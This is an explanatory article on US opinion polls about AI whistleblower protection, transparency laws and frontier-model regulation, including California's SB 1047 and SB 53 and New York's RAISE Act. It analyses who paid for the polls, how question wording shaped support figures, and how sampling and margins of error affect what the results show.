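# Opinion polls on AI whistleblower protection, transparency laws and stronger AI regulation in the United States

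## The bills, the pollsters and how to read their numbers

Since 2023, advocacy groups, business lobbies, AI companies and universities in the United States have polled the public about rules for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train the most powerful general AI models. Most of these polls concern bills in California, New York and the US Congress. The measures range from mild ones, such as a duty to publish safety plans or a ban on punishing workers who report dangers, to a rule that no company may release a model until a public body has approved it.

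Poll results vary widely, even for a single bill. Support for California's SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 80%. Campaigners still cited the figures. When the governor vetoed the bill, one of its backers published a protest titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (Economic Security California Action, 2024). Critics replied that the question wording had produced the support. To judge that dispute, readers need to know roughly what the bills contained, who paid for the polls and what a poll percentage can and cannot show.

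### Four bills

| Bill | Main duties for frontier developers | Whistleblower protection | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Follow a written safety protocol, assess models for catastrophic risk before release, keep the ability to shut them down, hire an outside auditor; liability in court | Yes, for employees and contractors | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
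| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes, for employees | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish and follow safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Nothing new | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
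| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | No safety duties, only a ban on retaliation | Yes, for current and former employees and contractors | Introduced on 15 May 2025; not law as of August 2026 |

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Kohler (2024) described its requirements in *All Eyes on Sacramento* shortly before the veto. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" that their models would not cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty event or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would have let the state attorney general sue for damages and, in limited circumstances, civil penalties. In the polls, "liability" means this legal responsibility of a developer for harm that its model causes. Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill, while Anthropic gave it measured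 support.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. In the same letter, he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

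Newsom then convened a working group, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on its June 2025 report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the July draft, describes a narrower, "light-touch" measure. Under the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow its own framework for handling catastrophic risk, but the law does not prescribe how safe a model must be. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, in the newsletter Transformer, SB 53 relies on transparency, whereas SB 1047 would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm.

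The original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the final version and barred developers from deploying models that posed unreasonable risks of death or injury. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) report in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that Hochul pushed for wording closer to California's after the legislature had passed the bill. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed it in December on condition that it be amended further, and the law firm Davis Polk says the final version takes effect in January 2027. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), highlights two remaining differences from California's law, a shorter deadline for incident reports and a new state office funded by developers'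 fees. The act adds no whistleblower protection, probably because, as Phillips-Robins and Singer suggest, existing New York law may already apply.

The federal bill deals only with whistleblowers. Existing American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report that someone has broken a law, and an engineer who believes a model is dangerous may have no broken law to point to. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) presents the bill as a bipartisan effort by Coons, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect workers who report violations of federal law, and also those who report that a company has not dealt with a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job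 back with double back pay, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 protects a narrower set of reports. Apart from violations of the act itself, it covers reports of danger only where the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the Senate, which referred it to a committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the bill was still a proposal and that the two senators had also offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the defence bill had passed the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee,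 according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

None of the four bills required government permission to release a model, so polls about pre-release approval, including licensing, are about a stronger rule than any of the bills contained. The bills' texts also changed over time. In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 set the catastrophe threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the committee wanted outside audits from 2030. The final law has a threshold of 50 and no audits, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection, according to a late analysis for the California Legislature. Poll respondents react to the description they are given, which may match an earlier version of the bill or may not match any version well.

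### Who pays for the polls

Much of the polling comes from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded to advocate oversight of AI and, above all, policies against catastrophic outcomes. In its September 2024 press release *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would fill that role. It planned to use its polls to establish itself with lawmakers as an expert on AI safety, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

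Other polling clients have equally obvious stakes. In California, the "sponsor" of a bill is often an outside group that promotes it, while the legislator is its author. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 1047 and later co-sponsored SB 53 with Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which opposed SB 1047, thanked Newsom for vetoing it and said it would have stifled innovation. AI companies have commissioned polls about laws that would apply to them. University centres are not trying to pass or defeat a bill, but they also have to choose how to word their questions.

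Polls commissioned by groups with a stake in the result warrant caution. The client can choose the topic, wording and order of the questions, decide which findings to headline, and withhold unwelcome results. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) note in their research review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, that political pollsters generally keep their findings private, so the published polls may be the ones that suit the clients.

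None of this makes a published number false. The answers still come from respondents, and a group that wants to persuade legislators has some reason to avoid a survey that its opponents could publicly discredit. Readers can check what people were asked in the topline, the document that gives the exact wording and overall result of every question. Dreksler and colleagues likewise advise readers to check the detailed results instead of relying on the presenter's summary. A topline doesn't show whether other polls went unpublished, which is one reason to compare polls from clients who wanted different answers.

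### What the question does to the answer

A one-sided question describes a proposal using only one side's arguments or terms. Two invented examples are "Do you support a bill to stop AI companies from releasing models that could help terrorists?" and "Do you support a bill that would bury California's start-ups in paperwork?" A campaigner could offer either as a description of SB 1047. A large majority answering yes to the first would show that people dislike the thought of AI-assisted terrorism, but it would be much weaker evidence of how they would vote after hearing the case against the bill.

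Two-sided questions are meant to supply that case. AIPI wrote the questions for its September 2024 poll with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The first question listed the bill's main requirements, then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry, and finally the supporters' argument that future models might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is much fairer than either invented example, but balance is a matter of judgement. The supporters' argument came last, and a biological weapon is easier to picture than a concentrated software market. Ball's part in the drafting is better evidence of fair wording than the presence of two arguments.

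A forced-choice question makes people pick between stated policies instead of supporting or opposing one. Voters in the same poll were asked whether California should take the lead in regulating AI if Congress does nothing, or whether only the federal government should act, to avoid a confusing patchwork of state laws. Those who wanted no regulation had to pick the closer option or stay undecided. A forced choice can show trade-offs that a yes-or-no question doesn't, but its percentages measure preferences between the options offered, so they aren't comparable with "support" figures from other polls.

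Many people can be unsure about a technical bill, and how many say so depends largely on whether the questionnaire offers a "not sure" option. In one of the AIPI and Ball questions, 48% sided with SB 1047's supporters, 33% sided with its opponents, and 19% were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises the supporters' share to 59% (48 divided by 81). Reports can also leave out middle answers. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits and 14% thought the reverse. A headline saying that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one would be correct, but it would omit the largest group, the 43% who said the risks and benefits were equal.

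Critics of a slanted question sometimes call the whole survey a "push poll". Strictly speaking, a push poll is a sham in which callers pose as pollsters to spread a damaging message to as many voters as possible, with little interest in their answers. Questioning a thousand people and publishing the results would be an ineffective way to do that. In debates over AI bills, people use the term loosely to mean heavily one-sided wording. Such wording can be a serious fault, and readers can usually check the topline to see whether the criticism is fair.

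### Samples and the margin of error

Pollsters in this field mostly work online, often with opt-in panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. In a probability sample, by contrast, everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. Dreksler and colleagues report on a database of mostly academic AI surveys carried out between 2014 and 2023. Researchers recruited online without quotas or adjustments in 43% of the studies, made some correction in 39%, and drew a probability sample in only 18%.

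Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting. If a panel has too few people without a college degree, the pollster counts each of their answers more heavily. For its poll with Ball, AIPI used web panels and weighted the answers by education, gender, race, engagement with the survey and the 2020 vote. Weighting can correct imbalances in those traits, but it may do little about others. People who answer online surveys could well differ from their neighbours in how much they use or follow AI. The direction of any resulting bias is hard to predict, because people who understand AI better tend to be both more optimistic about it and more worried about certain risks.

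Weighting also has a price, and it shows up in the margin of error. For a simple random sample, the conventional 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 1,000 the square root comes to 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. If the true figure were 50%, about 95 of every 100 such samples would land between 46.9% and 53.1%.

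AIPI has reported a margin of ±5.2 points for a poll of about 1,000 people. That looks like a slip until one allows for the weights. Running the formula backwards, with p at one half, gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise:

effective n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.052)² ≈ 355

So the thousand interviews gave about as much information as 355 from a simple random sample. Weighting has this effect when it makes the result depend heavily on a few respondents. Suppose a group makes up 40% of the population but only 100 of 1,000 respondents. Each respondent in the group must count four times, and everyone else two-thirds of a time. The effective sample size is approximately the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 1,000,000 divided by 2,000, or 500, which gives a margin of error of ±4.4 points.

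The poll with Ball needed less weighting. It had 1,018 respondents and a stated margin of ±3.5 points, which implies an effective sample of about 780. Margins are wider for subgroups. If a poll of 1,000 includes 250 Republicans, their result has a margin of ±6.2 points even before weighting, so claims about support "across party lines" rest on less precise figures than the main result. These calculations also assume random sampling, but members of opt-in panels volunteer, so any margin stated for such a panel is a rough guide at best.

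The margins of error, ±3.1 and ±5.2 points, don't account for question wording. They are calculated only from the share giving an answer and the number of respondents, so a loaded question put to a million people would still have a tiny margin of error. In the AIPI and Ball poll, support for SB 1047 was 62% on the first question but 48% on the one that named prominent supporters and opponents. The same 1,018 people answered both questions, and the 14-point gap is more than four times the stated margin.

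## Seven polls on SB 1047, from 28% to 80% support

Four organisations with a stake in SB 1047 ran or paid for seven polls on it between May and September 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that co-sponsored the bill, was the first to commission one, and David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) summarises the answers. AIPI then ran three polls, in July, early August and late August. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) contains the July questions, and its *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* gives the early August results. The late August figure comes from Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covered the polls for The American Prospect.

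On the other side, CalChamber hired the polling firm Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024), a partner at the firm, reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that opponents of the bill clearly outnumbered supporters. In September, YouGov polled voters nationwide for another co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, which reported the results in *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). AIPI ran its joint poll with Dean Ball the same month.

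| Client (pollster) | Dates in 2024 | Sample and stated margin | Question | Support–oppose | Supporters among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm (David Binder Research) | 18–22 May | 800 likely voters, ±3.5 | One-sided, for | 77%–n/a | n/a |
| AIPI | 9 July | 1,000 respondents, ±5.2 | Two-sided | 59%–20% | 75% |
| AIPI | 4–5 August | 1,000 voters, ±4.9 | Two-sided | 65%–25% | 72% |
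| CalChamber (Bold Decision) | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely voters, ±3.1 | One-sided, against | 28%–46% | 38% |
| AIPI | Late August | n/a | Two-sided | 70%–n/a | n/a |
| Economic Security Project Action (YouGov) | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide, ±3.1 | One-sided, for | 78%–12%; then 80% "sign it" | 87% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely voters, ±3.5 | Two-sided | 62%–25% | 71% |

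All the samples are Californian except YouGov's. The last column leaves out people who were neutral or unsure, so AIPI's July figure is 59 divided by 79. Support in the two-sided polls is then within a narrow range, 71% to 75%, even though a sceptic of the bill helped write one of them. The outliers, 38% and 87%, both came from one-sided questions.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

Binder's question described SB 1047 without naming it, as a "proposal" requiring companies that build the most powerful AI systems to test them for safety risks before release. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as "shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons", the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards", and the attorney general could hold it accountable if it didn't. This is a fair outline of the bill's core, although it refers to "California companies" and the bill covered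 any developer doing business in the state. But the question mentioned no drawbacks, and it left out audits and the industry's objections. Of all respondents, 77% supported the proposal, including 55% who supported it "strongly". Support rose to 82% after they heard more about the core provisions.

Four months later YouGov used a nearly identical description, adding a preface that explained that the California legislature had passed the bill and that its effects could be national. It found 78% support. The client's press release, Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), presents this as matching Binder's result. It did, but the shared wording is a likely reason. The match is still useful evidence about sampling, because the results differed by one point even though Binder reached Californians from the voter file by phone, text and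 email, while YouGov interviewed people online across the country. Neither pollster tested whether support would hold after respondents heard an argument against the bill.

Bold Decision first presented AI to respondents as an economic opportunity. Before mentioning SB 1047, it told them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. (The state has about 39 million people.) Respondents then rated how important it was for California to lead the industry. The next question described the bill as creating a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". Respondents read that "small startup companies" could be fined tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats" and that, according to "some", burdensome rules like these could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Bold Decision gave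 no argument for the bill and left out its purpose, which was to prevent catastrophes. It then asked respondents to answer "given everything you just read".

The question's wording had some basis in the bill, which did carry penalties. In early August the bill also still provided for a new Frontier Model Division, though the division's job was to oversee compliance with safety requirements. Wiener removed the division on 15 August, three days after the interviews ended, so part of the question was out of date by the time the Chamber publicised the answers. The claim about small start-ups is harder to defend, because the bill's threshold was $100 million in training costs, which The American Prospect pointed out was above the estimated cost of any known model.

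AIPI gave both sides' arguments. Its July question described a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents, whose arguments came last, said the law would harm innovation, create red tape, push companies out of the state and hit small and open-source developers hardest. Those arguments cover most of the Chamber's case. But AIPI also had opponents say that the bill's supporters "are fear mongering", which makes the opponents sound as if they are trading insults more than raising an objection.

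Comparing opposition to the bill with agreement with its opponents' arguments gives a rough check on whether AIPI's wording weakened the opponents' side. In July, 20% of respondents opposed the bill, but only 16% chose the opponents' arguments when AIPI asked whose they agreed with. In early August, 25% opposed the bill and again 16% agreed with the opponents. Quite a few people who disliked the bill apparently didn't recognise their reasons in AIPI's wording. In the joint poll, where Ball helped shape the arguments, 25% opposed the bill and 28% sided with its opponents. The criticism of AIPI's wording therefore has some merit, but it matters more for AIPI's figures on agreement with arguments than for its support figures, which barely differ from the joint poll's when unsure respondents are excluded.

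### The push-poll dispute

Lovely's article appeared on 28 August, the day the Assembly voted on the bill. CalChamber had got its result into Politico's California newsletter without at first publishing the full results, which Lovely obtained. Wiener told him that CalChamber's question was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill called the question "really badly biased" and was surprised that it had produced only 46% opposition. The strategist thought AIPI's question was much fairer, but acknowledged that people could argue about which pro and con arguments AIPI should have used.

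Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the question came directly from language in the bill, and she highlighted the passages on financial penalties. Those passages show that the Chamber didn't invent the penalties, but her reply doesn't explain why the question described small start-ups as paying them.

The charge that this was a push poll is right about the slant but not strictly accurate, since Bold Decision interviewed about a thousand people and the Chamber eventually released the results. The Chamber's 46% is best read as the level of opposition after voters hear only the case against the bill, some of it inaccurate. Even then, opposition fell short of a majority, and 26% stayed neutral.

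The bill's supporters weren't consistent about this standard. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, told Lovely that the big technology companies "can't even be trusted to ask an honest question". Two weeks later, the related group Economic Security Project Action commissioned the YouGov poll, which gave no opposing case. The Chamber's question was worse, because it misled people about who would pay, while YouGov's was incomplete. But a legislator couldn't learn from either one how voters would react to a real debate.

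### A six-point rise and a missing "not sure"

AIPI's support figure went up from 59% in July to 65% in early August. It would be easy to see growing enthusiasm in that. But the stated margins apply to each poll separately, and for the difference between two independent samples they combine:

margin on the difference = √(5.2² + 4.9²) ≈ 7.1 points

The six-point rise in support is within that range, so chance could explain it. The other figures also suggest that opinion didn't shift toward the bill. Opposition rose from 20% to 25%, while the share who were unsure fell from 22% to 10%. Among people who took a side, support fell from 75% to 72%.

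Support in late August was 70%, 11 points above July's figure. Sampling error would not normally produce a gap that large, even if the later poll was as imprecise as the first. However, Lovely gives no figure for opposition, so the rise may be partly due to fewer respondents being unsure.

The second comparison is between two polls on whether Newsom should sign the bill. YouGov found 80% support for signing in September, and AIPI found 52% in July. Almost all of that gap could come from the answer options. AIPI let people say they weren't sure, and 34% did, while 14% wanted a veto. YouGov's published results show only two answers, "sign it" and "reject it". Leaving out AIPI's unsure respondents raises its share for signing to 52 ÷ (52 + 14), or 79%.

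That calculation assumes that unsure people, if pressed, would split like everyone else. YouGov's figures suggest they might not. On its first question, which offered "not sure", 78% supported the bill, 12% opposed it and 10% were unsure. On the later question, which didn't offer that option, 80% chose signing and 20% chose rejection. On balance, two points of the unsure went to signing and eight to rejection. If AIPI's unsure 34% had split the same way, its figure for signing would have been 52 + 0.2 × 34, or about 59%. This is only an illustration, because some people may have changed their minds between YouGov's questions. The 80% is a real answer to the question YouGov asked, but it doesn't show that four in five voters had a view about what Newsom should do.

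In its July poll, AIPI similarly asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no "not sure" option, and 60% chose "just right". Three questions earlier, 38% of the same people had been unsure how their legislators should vote on the bill.

### The joint poll with Dean Ball

AIPI presented the September poll as a response to criticism of the earlier research. Ball and AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, described the bill in drier terms than AIPI's previous polls had. In their description, developers would have to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. A new state board would regulate the models, and the attorney general could bring civil actions. The accusation of fear-mongering no longer appears, and the opponents' case is based on concentrated power and on open-source AI, which opponents consider essential for competition, innovation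 and even safety research.

After reading this, 62% supported the bill. Colson and Ball then asked respondents to choose between the bill's supporters and critics in two further questions. The first added the arguments that AI laws should focus on current harms and that long-term risks are a matter for the national government. The second listed most of the state legislature, the Los Angeles Times, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and a large trade union as supporters. The critics included the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many academics, start-ups and investors, who warned of vague language and burdens on smaller companies.

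| Question in the joint poll | For | Against | Unsure | Democrats for | Republicans for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 13% | 68% | 53% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, after further arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% | 61% | 46% |
| Agree more with supporters or opponents, with names attached | 48% | 33% | 19% | 50% | 47% |

The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. This is probably partly because people heard more of the case against the bill, but the question also changed. Supporting a bill isn't the same as agreeing with the people who campaign for it, which may explain some of the drop between the first two questions.

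From the first question to the third, support fell by 18 points among Democrats but only six among Republicans, which nearly closed the gap between them. Pelosi and Breed are Democrats, and Musk was by then an ally of Donald Trump, so many respondents to the third question were perhaps following familiar names. Voters in an actual campaign would see plenty of such names, so the 48–33 result may be a better guide than the 62–25 result to how a referendum on SB 1047 would have started out. AIPI took its headline, "2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it", from the 62–25 result, while the third question gives a ratio of about 1.5.

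Asked which worried them more, 54% of respondents chose bad actors using AI and 31% chose the concern central to Ball's argument, the concentration of power in big technology companies and closed models. AIPI's announcement includes no comment from Ball on these results.

An eighth poll, by the University of Southern California and two California state universities, is a partial check on the others, since the universities had no stake in the bill. They questioned 1,685 likely voters between 12 and 25 September. According to USC's *State poll* (2024), 56.9% supported SB 1047 and 14.7% opposed it, with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. Support and opposition were both a little lower than in the joint poll, and supporters made up 79% of those who took a side. The announcement describes the bill only as requiring developers to adopt safety measures. If respondents read something equally brief,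 they didn't see the case against the bill either. The universities published the result on 30 September, a day after the veto.

### How the campaigns used the figures

In June, *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), an edition of Politico's California newsletter, reported that 77% of likely voters supported SB 1047. The figure came from Binder's poll, whose respondents had supported an unnamed proposal. In September, Economic Security Project Action also presented support for an unnamed proposal as support for the bill when it put the 80% for signing in its headline. It added a poll by the Latino Community Foundation in which 75% of the state's Latino voters backed the bill.

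AIPI's July press release, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, quotes Colson on a "decisive public mandate" and on voters "from across the political spectrum". For the main question, it gives the results for Democrats and independents but not for Republicans, who favoured the bill by a smaller margin, 44% to 33%. It also reports 73% support for making companies test large models, but the topline shows 67% for that item and 73% for a question about emergency shutdown. The Future of Life Institute, in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), promoted the same poll as evidence of "broad and overwhelming support".

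AIPI's August poll focused on the provisions that Anthropic's proposed amendments would change, including the rules on whistleblowers and liability. Voters opposed moderating the bill by 55% to 23% and wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division by 56% to 16%. Colson called this an "undeniable public mandate" for the version that technology companies "haven't gotten their hands on". Wiener still removed the division from the bill the following week.

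CalChamber used its poll in the last days before the floor votes. Rosenblatt's summary cited the 46% opposition, a preference for federal over state policy, and voters' "great concern" that SB 1047 could hurt jobs and the economy. Both houses passed the bill. As it went to Newsom, Senator Scott Wiener's office cited "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated polls and said tech workers were even more supportive than the general public (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

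The claim about tech workers seems to rest on AIPI's July poll, and it is weakly supported. In AIPI's published breakdown, 64% of tech workers supported the bill, compared with 58% of everyone else. AIPI doesn't give the size of the group. If it had 200 people, a fifth of the sample, the margin of error would be about ±7 points even before weighting. The group's other answers are erratic, as one would expect from a small group. Tech workers were 14 points more likely than others to want Newsom to sign the bill, but no more likely to want their legislators to vote for it (46% against 47%).

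In July, AIPI also asked respondents how they would react if their state representative supported SB 1047, but it left the result out of the press release. 47% said it wouldn't make a difference to their vote, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that representative, and 16% said they would be more likely to vote against. This still favours the bill, but support fell as the questions came closer to political action. Among the same respondents, 59% supported the bill, 52% supported Newsom signing it and 47% supported their legislators voting for it. AIPI acknowledged in its August and September releases that AI was less salient to voters than other issues. A governor could therefore believe the favourable polls and still expect a veto to do him little political harm.

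After the veto, Ball urged the two camps to try again with smaller pieces of the bill, and suggested starting with audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements.

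## Polls on whistleblower protection and transparency laws

California enacted two of Ball's three suggestions, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements, exactly a year after the veto. Most polls on these milder measures show larger majorities in favor than the two-sided polls on SB 1047. But the questions often describe something other than the law legislators passed, and several give no opposing argument.

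### Whistleblower protection

AIPI has asked about AI whistleblower protection at least three times, and each time 69% of respondents favoured it. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, an AIPI press release, reports the earliest result, from a national poll in June 2024. AIPI asked again in its August 2024 California poll on SB 1047. The latest result, in AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), is for a question that named the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. MassINC Polling Group's *Anthropic AI Survey* (2026), a Massachusetts poll sponsored by Anthropic, also includes a whistleblower question.

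| Poll | Sample and stated margin | What the question proposed | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2024 | 1,481 voters nationwide, ±5.0 | Make it illegal to retaliate against an employee who leaks information to the public suggesting that the company is compromising safety | n/a | 69% support |
| AIPI, August 2024 | 1,000 California voters, ±4.9 | Broad protection (any safety concern, contractors included) or narrow protection (direct employees only, violations of the safety policy only) | Both sides | 69% broad, 17% narrow |
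| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters nationwide, ±4.2 | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Both sides | 69% support, 14% oppose |
| MassINC Polling Group, June–July 2026 | 1,264 Massachusetts registered voters, ±3.7 | Protect employees who report serious safety problems from retaliation | None | 88% support, 6% oppose |

AIPI asked about a different policy each time it found 69%, and one of its samples was Californian, so the repeated figure doesn't show that opinion is stable. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation* concerns leaks to the public, while the 2026 question concerns reports to the government. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* treats these as separate levels of disclosure, with reports inside the company as another. The difference matters to a company because a regulator can check a report and keep trade secrets confidential, but competitors can read any secrets that a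 newspaper prints.

SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That list doesn't include journalists, so AIPI's 2024 question proposed a broader right than California's law. One might have expected it to get less support than reporting to officials, but perhaps respondents reacted to the idea of protecting someone who warns of danger and paid little attention to who receives the warning. A pollster could test this by putting each version to a random half of the same sample.

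The August 2024 question combined two choices, who gets protection and what they may report, so a voter who wanted to protect contractors only when they reported violations had no matching option. Respondents clearly preferred wider protection to the narrower scheme that AIPI associated with Anthropic's proposed amendments, but the results don't show how many of them cared about contractors.

Legislators dropped contractors from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025. The law's specific protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this excludes consultants, external auditors and every employee whose work doesn't directly address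 such risks. SB 53 thus protects a narrower group than the option that only 17% of AIPI's respondents chose, which covered all direct employees. However, it protects slightly more kinds of report, because it includes catastrophic dangers as well as violations.

California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report law-breaking. But an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no law can't rely on SB 53.

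Of the four questions, AIPI's 2026 question best tests opinion on an actual bill. AIPI told respondents that the federal bill would protect employees who report safety risks or legal violations and would override restrictive non-disclosure agreements. This description is close to the bill, though it omits contractors, whom the bill also covers. The question also included two objections that a company lawyer could well make: that the bill could lead to costly legal disputes, and that employees might "leak proprietary information under the guise of safety concerns". One phrase leans towards supporters, because AIPI stated as fact, before giving either side's case, that restrictive non-disclosure agreements "currently prevent many AI employees from speaking out".

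The bill had the support of 70% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats. The margin of error for Republicans alone is roughly ±7 points, so the two-point difference is not meaningful. The lack of a large party gap is more informative, since Democrats were 15 points more supportive than Republicans in the joint poll on SB 1047. However, AIPI called the whistleblower bill "bipartisan" and named a Republican and a Democratic senator as its authors, which probably helped keep support similar across the parties.

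The Massachusetts figure of 88% is higher partly because fewer people there were unsure. Among those with an opinion, support is 94% in Massachusetts and 83% in AIPI's poll. The remaining 11-point gap may be roughly how much mentioning lawsuits and leaked secrets lowers support. Party made almost no difference to AIPI's result, so Massachusetts's Democratic lean probably doesn't explain the gap.

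The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that helped Senator Grassley draft the federal bill, also cites an earlier poll that wasn't about AI. Marist surveyed likely voters for Whistleblower Network News. Smulison, in *NWC Launches Congressional Survey on the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, reports that 81% wanted Congress to prioritise stronger laws for employees who report corporate fraud, and that 86% supported stronger protection for federal whistleblowers. Fraud is already illegal, however, and the AI bill's main novelty is to protect people who report dangers that may break no law. AIPI's 69% is therefore much better evidence of support for this bill, even though it is lower.

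### Transparency requirements

No published poll appears to have asked voters about SB 53 by name, even though its supporters had used polls heavily in the fight over SB 1047. For its broader *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), the advocacy group TechEquity commissioned a survey of 1,400 adults and focus groups with 21 people about their hopes and fears about AI and what they wanted from government. Carnegie California (2025), part of a foreign-policy think tank, also published what it calls the broadest statewide survey on AI to date. The closest evidence of opinion on SB 53's provisions comes from polls on other bills.

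In its August 2024 poll, AIPI asked whether companies should be able to redact information from the safety protocols that SB 1047 would have made them publish. Of those polled, 51% said no and 25% said yes. This was the narrowest lead among the five disputed points that AIPI tested.

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. AIPI's summary doesn't mention such conditions. A voter who opposes redactions in general might still accept a company withholding details of how it guards its models against theft. The 51% therefore suggests some suspicion of company secrecy, but it doesn't measure support for SB 53's redaction rules.

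### The RAISE Act as a testing law

In New York, Beacon Research interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May 2025 and found that 84% supported the RAISE Act, a transparency bill, and 8% opposed it. Shelter (2025) reported the result on 9 June in *NEW POLL*, an article that the news site Empire Report labelled "sponsored content". Shelter runs Beacon and has long polled for the campaign committee of New York's Assembly Democrats. The article doesn't name the poll's client, so readers can't judge whether the client had an interest in the result.

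Shelter describes the act as requiring companies to test their most advanced systems for catastrophic risks, such as disruption to the power grid, before release. If the tests revealed serious threats, companies would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. This closely resembles the one-sided description of SB 1047 that David Binder Research and YouGov used the year before, when 77% and 78% of voters supported it. If Beacon's question used similar wording, the 84% is about what one would expect.

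The description had some basis in the bill's original ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, since a developer could hardly judge those risks without tests. But Shelter mentions neither publishing a safety plan nor reporting serious incidents, the duties now central to the act. On the New York State Senate website, the sponsor puts the plan first and says the largest companies must have one. The poll can't show what New Yorkers thought of the version Hochul later negotiated.

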